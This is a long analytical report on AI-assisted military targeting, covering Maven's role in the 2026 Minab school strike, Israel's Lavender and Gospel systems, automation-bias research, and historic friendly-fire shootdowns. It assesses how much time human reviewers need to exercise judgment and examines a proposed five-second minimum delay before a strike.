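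A mobile launcher is hard to find before it drives off, and software that searches images can save minutes. A headquarters stays in place, but its occupants can leave and others can move in without the database entry being updated. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the US military's AI is mostly designed for unknown or moving targets, not for fixed ones that analysts have already identified.

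### From a database entry to a launch

A building on an Iranian naval base might enter the process as a database record. The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the main database and gives each potential target a "basic encyclopedia" entry, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual typing. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the automated replacement is years behind schedule and that some of the target data used during the war in Syria were 10 or 20 years old.

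Planners nominate the building if destroying it would serve the aims of the operation. Analysts can then vet it by checking that the intelligence behind the entry is accurate. US doctrine makes this step optional, although a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a war. Civilian-harm specialists may map the surroundings, estimate how many civilians are nearby and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The target also goes through the usual legal review, choice of weapon and commander's approval, and reviewers normally check it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

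The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, now connects most of these steps. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 by sorting drone video, and it combines more than 150 data sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. The table also draws on Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Albergotti, and the peace research website Vision of Humanity.

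| Step | What Maven reportedly does | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Combines target entries with satellite, radar and other data | Keep the entries up to date |
| Nomination | Suggests targets and ranks them | Decide which ones serve the operation |
| Vetting | Brings the intelligence together; since spring 2026 or later, also looks for inconsistencies | Confirm that the building is still in military use |
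| Legal and civilian-harm review | No specific function reported | Judge whether the attack is lawful and whom it may hurt |
| Weapon choice | Proposes a unit, a munition and a direction of attack | Accept or change the plan |
| Approval | Presents the finished proposal on screen | Authorise the strike or send the proposal higher up |
| Assessment | Reviews damage reports and drafts new target lists | Judge what the strike achieved |

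Maven also contains a large language model, software trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and write summaries. In the first weeks of the Iran war, this model was Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of what it did differ. Vision of Humanity describes it putting intelligence reports into plain language for officers, and Albergotti describes it scanning and summarising documents. Klare writes that adding Claude let commanders generate lists of, for example, radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. The Decoder makes the strongest claim, crediting Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

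Some of this disagreement may be about words. If an officer asks for every radar station near a planned flight path and the model turns the request into a database search, writers could describe that as either summarising or suggesting targets. None of these accounts cites logs of what officers asked, so the model's influence on the choice of targets remains uncertain. In March the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to allow the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google, xAI and OpenAI are candidates to replace Claude, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

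### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, roughly 340 a day. Maven supported nearly all the American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary citing Reuters. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, found that the United States and Israel claimed more targets in 100 hours than the coalition against Islamic State did in its first six months (*'We want to use it for everything'*, The Independent).

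In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and work out how each one served the operation. People involved in the Pentagon's review of the Minab strike told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Palantir's Chad Wahlquist claims that 20 people now do targeting work that once took 2,000 intelligence officers, according to Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Wahlquist helps to build Maven, so that ratio needs independent confirmation.

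According to an essay copied on the link blog skybrian-links, the military's goal in 2024 was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If twenty people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The essay relies on public material, and the goal doesn't show what officers did in Iran.

Checking 1,000 targets takes 1,000 person-hours at an hour each, or about 33 at two minutes each. A hundred analysts could finish the hour-long checks in one ten-hour day. At $100 an hour, this would cost $100,000, a small fraction of the price of a Tomahawk cruise missile, but trained people may be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's first director, has called targeting a moribund career field and says that by 2017 he could barely fill the jobs.

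Faster drafting doesn't by itself force anyone to check less. The next table assumes a staff of 100 people working ten hours a day, with invented but plausible times for each target:

| Drafting | Checking | Targets prepared per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 hour | 250 |
| 3 minutes | 1 hour | About 950 |
| 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 12,000 |

Software that speeds up only the drafting lets the same staff prepare nearly four times as many targets without shortening any checks. Checking then takes up 95% of their working time, up from 25%. A commander who wants still more targets with the same staff can save little more time except by cutting the checks.

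More targets also mean more mistakes, even if the software makes none of its own. If 1% of database entries are out of date, a list of 250 targets would include about two or three wrong ones, and a list of 950 would include nine or ten. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, says that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies current military tasks (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

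### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, stood on land that had been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. By 2018, the school's brightly painted walls, football pitch and playground markings were visible from space.

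An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool was not connected to the official target database, so the remark never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Other staff reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

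The Decoder, citing The New York Times, adds that the military used seven-year-old imagery. If that is right, the images dated from about 2019, when the site already had its finished walls and painted playground. A closer look at them might have been enough, though a new photograph would have helped.

In the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left staff less time to finalise the targets. Planners hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on their list. They loaded the Minab site, still classified as a Guard facility, into Maven with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

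Several checks that might have caught the mistake then failed or never took place. Some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Officials involved in the investigation couldn't say why the staff expected this. According to The Decoder, Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included the optional vetting.

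No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of the Pentagon's teams for this work by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Commanders had also decided not to involve the group in planning. At an hour per target, one person would need 25 working weeks to check 1,000 targets, and ten people would need two and a half. The old team could have checked the whole list during a month of preparation, but not in the last two days.

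Officials aren't sure such a review would have raised doubts about the school. It would probably have had a better chance than most of the other checks, because mapping the civilian surroundings would have drawn attention to the kind of building that analysts had missed.

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds on Saturday 28 February, the first day of the Iranian working week. The governor of the province said they struck at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation said more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to KEYT, a local American broadcaster.

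### Whether the schedule was necessary

The United States set the deadline for the Minab strike by deciding when the war would start, and the target was a building that couldn't move. If a reviewer had asked for another week, planners could have left out this one of more than 1,000 targets and attacked it later, or not at all.

There was still a military argument for hitting many targets at once. After the first bombs fall, boats leave port, launchers scatter and commanders hide, so an attacker may never get as good a chance again. That argument is strong for boats and launchers but much weaker for buildings, and nothing prevented planners from attacking the mobile targets first.

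Time pressure also can't explain why the entry was wrong, because the analyst's remark was already almost seven years old when the war began. A slower decision in February would have helped only if somebody had used the time to examine the building.

It's also doubtful that the pace achieved what its supporters expected. Al-Monitor reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said a system that cuts the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. By July, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, was telling Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

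### Human error or too much trust in Maven

The first explanations in March blamed people. The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that Centcom officers had produced the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. According to Klare, officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime". Former military officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti much the same. Hürriyet Daily News reported that month that one former Pentagon official blamed the staff cuts.

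In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon investigation gave the Los Angeles Times a broader account of a series of smaller failures, including outdated intelligence, the compressed schedule, the staff cuts and too much reliance on the AI in Maven. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

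These accounts mostly fit together. The March reports explain how people and an old database caused a school to be listed as a naval building, and the September report adds an explanation of why nobody noticed the error in time. The September officials are better placed to know why it went unnoticed because they took part in the investigation, though they too spoke anonymously.

Palantir's denial can also be true, because software can work as its contract requires while staff rely on it for a check it doesn't perform. Two people familiar with the contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often form their own ideas of what the tools do. Someone should have told Centcom's staff plainly that Maven wasn't checking the age of the intelligence. It isn't clear from what is public so far whether that was Palantir's job or the military's.

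There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on its own to attack the school, as Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* points out. Without Maven, the database would still have contained the same wrong entry, but staff working by hand would have prepared fewer targets, so the school might not have been among the first thousand.

The Pentagon hasn't published its report, so all of this rests on leaks and outside evidence such as satellite images. The investigators submitted their findings in April. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon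 to hand them over.

Without waiting for the Pentagon, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. In a letter, Senator Tim Kaine has pressed Hegseth about the school's place on lists of supposedly "verified targets" (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026).

### Whether AI could have caught the error

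Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software could have compared old and new satellite images and found the walls, and an internet search could have found the school. Reuters even found the school in Iranian business listings.

This is convincing up to a point, because software can spot a new wall between two photographs much more easily than it can tell a launcher from a good wooden copy. But by Albergotti's own account, human reviewers usually requested a computer comparison only after they had noticed something odd. The comparison would therefore have run only if a person had already suspected a change.

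Running the comparison on every target would remove that problem. Suppose that ten of 1,000 entries are out of date, and that the software flags nine of them along with 5% of the up-to-date ones. Analysts would then examine about 59 targets. At an hour each, that would take 59 hours instead of 1,000, which would fit even a very tight schedule. The software would still miss one outdated entry, and analysts might look less carefully at unflagged targets.

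The software would also need the right data. It couldn't have found the 2019 remark without access to the tool that contained it, and The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main target database. A language model with access to everything could have found the remark quickly. An ordinary link between that tool and the target database could also have revealed it, without any AI, by showing all comments on a site next to its entry.

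Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target for reasons to disqualify it. According to a person familiar with the work, it has already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Centcom has also tightened its procedures and uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. The changes suggest that the military thinks software can catch such errors, but nobody has published how many it catches or misses. Centcom could measure this by adding known outdated entries to a practice list and counting how many the software flags.

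Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of a strike, because then nobody learns whether the tools are making things better or worse. After the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency by early July for the third and most thorough stage of the damage assessment, a stage the agency almost always carries out, according to KEYT. Lewis adds that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so companies don't supply them.

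### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raised the question of hurried approval before the Iran war did. The two systems that have attracted the most attention are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which reportedly scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

The Israeli military's Gospel system is an example of AI listing targets faster than people can. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said in a 2023 interview that Gospel had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year. The military has said that it aims for a complete match between the system's recommendation and a person's identification. The match rate alone is a poor measure of quality, because officers could achieve a perfect match by approving every recommendation.

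The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that early in the war the Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, and the sources said the main check was whether the target was a man. They also said the military knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that the military allowed strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians.

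Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts would need 37 ten-hour days. If the 10% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Israel didn't attack everyone on the list, so these totals don't measure strikes.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces could attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

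The two sides disagree about what happened in practice. Both could be right about the written rules, because a rule that requires an independent examination doesn't prevent someone from spending only 20 seconds on it. Six officers' detailed accounts of the same procedure are substantial evidence, but the officers are anonymous, and no outsider has been able to check their figures against records. Israel could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long analysts spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

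Longer checks would also help less with Lavender's targets than with the school in Minab. Anyone who opened a recent photograph of the school could have seen a playground. Judging whether a man belongs to Hamas may depend on phone records, contacts and a shared name, and an analyst might still be unsure after an hour of reading. The analyst can still reject the target, but a commander who wants many strikes has reason to discourage rejections.

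In Gaza, too, the deadline was mostly the military's choice. Abraham's sources said that another program alerted the military when a marked man entered his family home, which often led to a night attack. Because most people go home again, the military could usually have waited for the next alert if an analyst had needed one more day. Haste would be easier to justify if the man were about to take part in an attack, but the reason would then be that plan rather than his presence at home.

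### When the target can leave

A mobile launcher leaves much less time to decide. Suppose one stops in the open for 20 minutes. Analysts take 10 minutes to find it in the incoming images, an officer takes 4 to decide, and a bomb from a nearby aircraft takes 8 to arrive. The total is 22 minutes, so the launcher escapes. If software finds it in one minute, the total falls to 13, and the officer could take up to 11 minutes to decide with the bomb still arriving in time.

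In air strikes, AI can give the officer more time to decide by finding the launcher sooner, as earlier radar detection does in missile defence. It can't help if the weapon is too far away to arrive before the launcher leaves. A Tomahawk flying at 0.25 km/s takes 33 minutes to cover 500 km. The launcher will be gone by then, even if software finds it at once and an officer approves the strike immediately.

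Extra minutes are useful only if the officer can use them to learn something. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike during the October 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance cameras were watching the compound. The AI system Maven quickly detected a vehicle that people had missed but did not identify it, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

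The survivor, who gave his name as Barakat, said the men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Helicopters killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection didn't show who was in it. The raid was about 300 m away, so a car carrying a bomb towards the troops at 30 km/h would have reached them in about 36 seconds. The commander needed to know where the car was going and whether its passengers were armed, and faster detection helped only if it left him enough time to find out. Without Maven, the three men might have got home unnoticed, but a real attacker might also have reached the troops.

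Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), a companion study of early Maven use in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased after the software arrived and found no evidence that Maven reduced it. The increase alone doesn't show that Maven was responsible, because an army can carry out more strikes or loosen its rules at the same time. But the study weakens the claim that AI targeting has already proved safer.

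The first individual strikes for which the US military publicly acknowledged using Maven, in Iraq in February 2024, killed a civilian. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. One death isn't enough to tell whether the software made those strikes more or less accurate. The Pentagon would have to compare similar strikes prepared with and without Maven, and investigate the deaths after both.

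## What human supervisors can do in the time available

An analyst preparing an air strike can often ask for another day, but an operator watching an aircraft approach may have less than a minute. In that time, the operator's veto is worth having only if it stops enough mistaken shots to make up for the correct ones it blocks. On average, its value for each recommendation the machine makes is

e × c × H − (1 − e) × f × D

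- e is the share of recommendations that are wrong.
- c is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator stops.
- f is the share of correct recommendations that the operator stops by mistake.
- H is the harm done by attacking the wrong object.
- D is the damage a real weapon does if nobody fires at it.

Suppose the machine is wrong 2% of the time and the operator mistakenly stops 2% of its correct recommendations. If a minute of checking catches 80% of the errors, then out of 1,000 recommendations the operator rightly stops 16 and wrongly stops about 20. If a few seconds of checking catch only 20%, the operator rightly stops 4 and still wrongly stops about 20. The hurried veto is then worth having only if a wrong attack does at least about five times as much harm as a missed weapon. That may be true if the wrong target is an airliner and the missed weapon is a small drone, but not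 if the missed weapon could sink the ship.

### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

To use a veto well, an operator needs what psychologists call situation awareness. Mica Endsley divided it into three levels in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). The first is perceiving what is there, such as a dot on the screen that shows an object at 3,000 m. The second is understanding what it means, such as that the object is climbing away from an airport along an airline route. The third is projecting what will happen next, such as that the object will pass overhead in two minutes, still climbing. A mistake at one level usually carries through to the next.

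Much of the evidence on how long people take to understand a situation comes from research on cars that drive themselves until a person has to take over. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and estimated their speeds relative to their own car. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, with the improvement levelling off at about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. Predicting where a car will be requires knowing its speed, so it probably takes much longer than seeing where the car is now.

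People can also take control before they understand the situation. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if the driver had been busy with another task. Individual times ranged from about 2 to nearly 26 seconds. A time limit set at the median would be too short for half the drivers.

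These figures apply only roughly to air defence. A trained operator already watching the screen should be faster than a driver who was reading. But drivers can see the road directly, know what normal traffic looks like, and don't have to deal with decoys.

### Agreeing with the machine

Extra time doesn't help much if the operator accepts the software's output without checking it adequately. This tendency, called automation bias, can be large even in a simple task. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students did a simulated flying task with instruments that were always right. Students without an automated aid missed about 3% of the events that needed a response, while students with an aid missed 41% of the same events when the aid failed to flag them.

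*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting than no course. But the participants were members of the public, so the results are a better guide to the attitudes recruits might arrive with than to the error rates of trained crews.

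*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 558 people made simulated drone-strike decisions. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they decided whether to launch a strike. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in about 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

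If operators gave way that often, c in the veto formula could be no higher than about 0.33 to 0.42, even if they had noticed every error at first. Real air-defence operators would probably do better because they can look at the track again. The participants had only a brief memory to rely on, so it was reasonable for them to doubt it.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

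The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing through about 3,700 m and transmitting a civilian code. But the crew told the captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and speeding up. One operator had reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still set to the airport's distance and picked up another aircraft there. A sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it. The ship radioed several warnings, but the airliner's pilots didn't answer.

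The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. The crew detected the aircraft but misidentified it, so they expected it to attack. The displays made this mistake easier to make, because the large screens didn't show altitude and operators had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

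The system had also changed the airliner's track number. Some analysts suspect that the captain asked about the old number, which by then belonged to an American aircraft that really was descending.

### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic friend-or-foe challenge, received no valid reply and fired in self-defence.

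The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. It also found that the criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were far too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery hadn't loaded one of the two sets of identification codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the unit had only limited contact with others. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

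The US Army then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, which added a human step before firing. On 2 April Patriot missiles still destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group citing a study by the Army researcher John Hawley, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and this automatically started the engagement. Hawley writes that the officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot in the heat of the moment. The officer took the added step without realising that it was the decision to fire.

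The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties while Patriot had faced nine ballistic missile attacks. With more than 4,500 friendly flights for every attack, even a low rate of misclassification was dangerous.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and put its air defences on alert for a response. A few hours later, a short-range missile unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the unit had moved and failed to realign its radar, leaving a direction error of 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran's main international airport, but on the operator's screen it seemed to be approaching from the south-west, and he took it for a cruise missile.

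With an error that large, an object 10 km away appears about 16 km from its true position. According to the Iranian report, the operator tried to tell his command centre about the object, but the message didn't get through. He fired about 45 seconds later without the permission he needed, and fired a second missile about half a minute after the first. In the days after the shootdown, the general in charge said the operator had only ten seconds to decide. The general may have been counting from a later moment.

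The account of the misaligned radar comes from Iran, which had an interest in presenting the shootdown as one operator's mistake. Canadian investigators found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but said Iran hadn't adequately explained the failures. They also criticised Iran's decision to keep the airspace open to airliners.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Just after 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the Iran war, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", and early rumours were that a ground battery such as Patriot had shot them down.

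A day later, people familiar with the episode suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter instead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The evidence is fairly good but incomplete. A video shows an F/A-18 close to an F-15E that has just been hit, and it is probably genuine, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026). The damage and the crew's survival also fit a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. The Wall Street Journal's sources said one F/A-18 shot down all three aircraft, but Binnie (2026) calls this claim uncorroborated in *Iran conflict 2026*.

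A pilot in this position would normally check for a friendly transponder code and, without one, fly close enough to identify the aircraft by eye. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots shouldn't attack an aircraft unless it shows hostile intent, even if its transponder is off. It isn't clear whether the F-15Es' transponders were on.

A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a controller on the ground might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the pilot might then have seen what he expected to see. He thought even that was barely plausible. He could imagine one accidental launch, but not three. Pilots can misidentify a target even when they can see it. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots visually misidentified two US Army helicopters over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people.

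Kuwait's forces had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. In June, three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their low-level raid on a US base had caused the confusion. They had an interest in taking credit, and the broadcast is not evidence of what the Kuwaiti pilot believed.

The investigation has not produced a public result. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in late September that the reasons for the misidentification were still unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses and cites only CENTCOM. How much time the pilot had and what his displays showed are therefore unknown, and nothing public suggests that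 an automatic weapon made the decision.

### What more time or automation would have changed

| Shootdown | Time to decide | Main failure | More time | More automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | 3 min 40 s | People misread correct data | Uncertain | Probably helpful, if it flagged the climb and the civilian code |
| Tornado | About 1 min | Machine misclassified; identification and communication also failed | Probably helpful | Helpful for sharing tracks, not for firing |
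| F/A-18 | Practically none after the "ready" order | Machine misclassified; officer misunderstood the setting | Probably helpful before the order | Harmful if it only sped up firing |
| Flight 752 | About 45 s | Misaligned radar; failed communication | Helpful if the message got through | Helpful for checking the radar's alignment |
| F-15Es | Unknown | Unknown, possibly a pilot's misidentification | Unknown | Unknown |

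The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case for waiting, because the inquiry thought the aircraft's classification would have corrected itself. More time might not have saved Iran Air 655, because the crew of the Vincennes already had several minutes of correct data and each new report seemed to confirm what they believed. Someone judging the same data independently might have helped more. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the Sides, was following the same aircraft and had decided it wasn't a threat.

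Automation would have helped most by checking the people and the equipment. A warning that the "attacker" was climbing would have contradicted what the Vincennes's captain was hearing. A program could have compared the radar readings near Tehran with known airline departures and reported that the directions didn't match. Automatic firing, however, would have launched at the Tornado sooner and wouldn't have corrected the misaligned radar near Tehran.

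These cases can't show how often human vetoes work, because inquiries follow disasters. When an operator correctly ignores a false alarm, there is usually no public report. To learn how valuable its operators are, an army would have to record those decisions too.

### The proposal for a five-second minimum

In 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the shot. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress. Current Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't specify how much time that takes.

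The proposal exempts defences for which any delay would be fatal. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives the examples of Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, and guns that shoot down mortar shells. The proposal also exempts other systems that intercept incoming munitions. The rule would mainly cover non-time-critical attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft.

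ARI derives the number from three kinds of evidence, and each has problems:

- Research on drivers, which it reads as showing that people understand very little in under three seconds and gain less after about seven. Lu and colleagues, whose study it cites, didn't test five seconds, and their participants were still getting better at judging speed after 20.
- A study of combat identification, which found that soldiers did worse when position updates were about ten seconds late. ARI treats this as an upper limit on useful delay. But the study measured the effect of old data, and a screen can keep updating while an operator thinks.
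- The Tornado shootdown, in which ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The British inquiry's figure was about a minute to decide, which makes the case much weaker evidence that people had too little time.

ARI says the Tornado case doesn't prove that five seconds would have been enough, and it presents the figure as a minimum that commanders can build on.

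The exemption for inbound munitions is a bigger problem. It would presumably depend on how the system classifies the target, since the target's true identity is not yet known. The Patriot software had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile, so both shots would have been exempt. The operator near Tehran thought he was firing at a cruise missile. The Vincennes's crew thought they were firing at an aircraft, which the rule would cover, but they had already taken far longer than five seconds. As written, the rule would probably not have prevented any of these four shootdowns.

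Congress could narrow the exemption, for example by requiring a second sensor to confirm the label wherever friendly or civilian aircraft are flying. Under that rule, the crew that shot down the Tornado would have had to wait for data from another unit, and a battery with poor communications might have been unable to defend itself against a real missile.

### Whether five seconds is too long or too short

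One objection is that a delay gives an advantage to an enemy that doesn't use one, which is a serious disadvantage in a close fight. For example, two armed vehicles might detect each other at the same moment. One fires after 1 second and the other after 6, and each shot takes 3 seconds to arrive and hits 70% of the time. The first shot arrives before the slower vehicle can fire, so the slower vehicle gets to shoot only if that shot misses, which happens 30% of the time. Without the delay, both would always get to shoot.

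ARI correctly replies that armed forces already work with delays from slow networks and limited computing power, but the new delay would add to those unless engineers removed an old one. The waiver is a better answer, because commanders could use it for close fights. Outside such fights, the delay often matters little. A boat travelling at 20 m/s moves only 100 m in five seconds, and a building doesn't move. If commanders waived the rule for every patrol, however, it would provide very little protection.

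The opposite objection, that five seconds is too short for judgement, is stronger. In that time an operator may notice a wrong label if the contradicting information is already on the screen, but can rarely call another unit, check a second sensor or find out who is in a vehicle. ARI argues that automatic and manual operation do not differ meaningfully when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which supports a longer minimum than the one ARI proposes.

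The proposal also sets a delay without requiring a minimum review time for each target. If 20 recommendations appeared together and their delays ran simultaneously, an operator could approve all 20 after five seconds, having spent an average of a quarter of a second on each. A rule requiring five seconds of review per target would allow at most 12 approvals a minute. That would slow some attacks, but it would have made no difference to the 20-second checks that Israeli officers described in Gaza, or to the school in Minab, which was on a target list before the war began.

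Still, ARI's proposal would usefully change the default, so that commanders have to justify removing people from a decision instead of people having to justify staying in it. Congress could do this without setting a number of seconds, by requiring human approval unless a commander records a reason for skipping it. A fixed time is easier to build into software and to inspect afterwards, but an inspector would also need to know what the operator did during that time.

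### Setting limits before activation

Much of the judgement can take place before the weapon is switched on, when there is time for it. Commanders can limit the area it may search, the classes of target it may attack and how long it stays active. A simple estimate of how many civilian vehicles a weapon would mistake for targets is

m × (ρA + rt)

where m is the chance of misclassifying each vehicle, ρ is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, A is the area, r is the number entering per hour and t is the number of hours the weapon is active.

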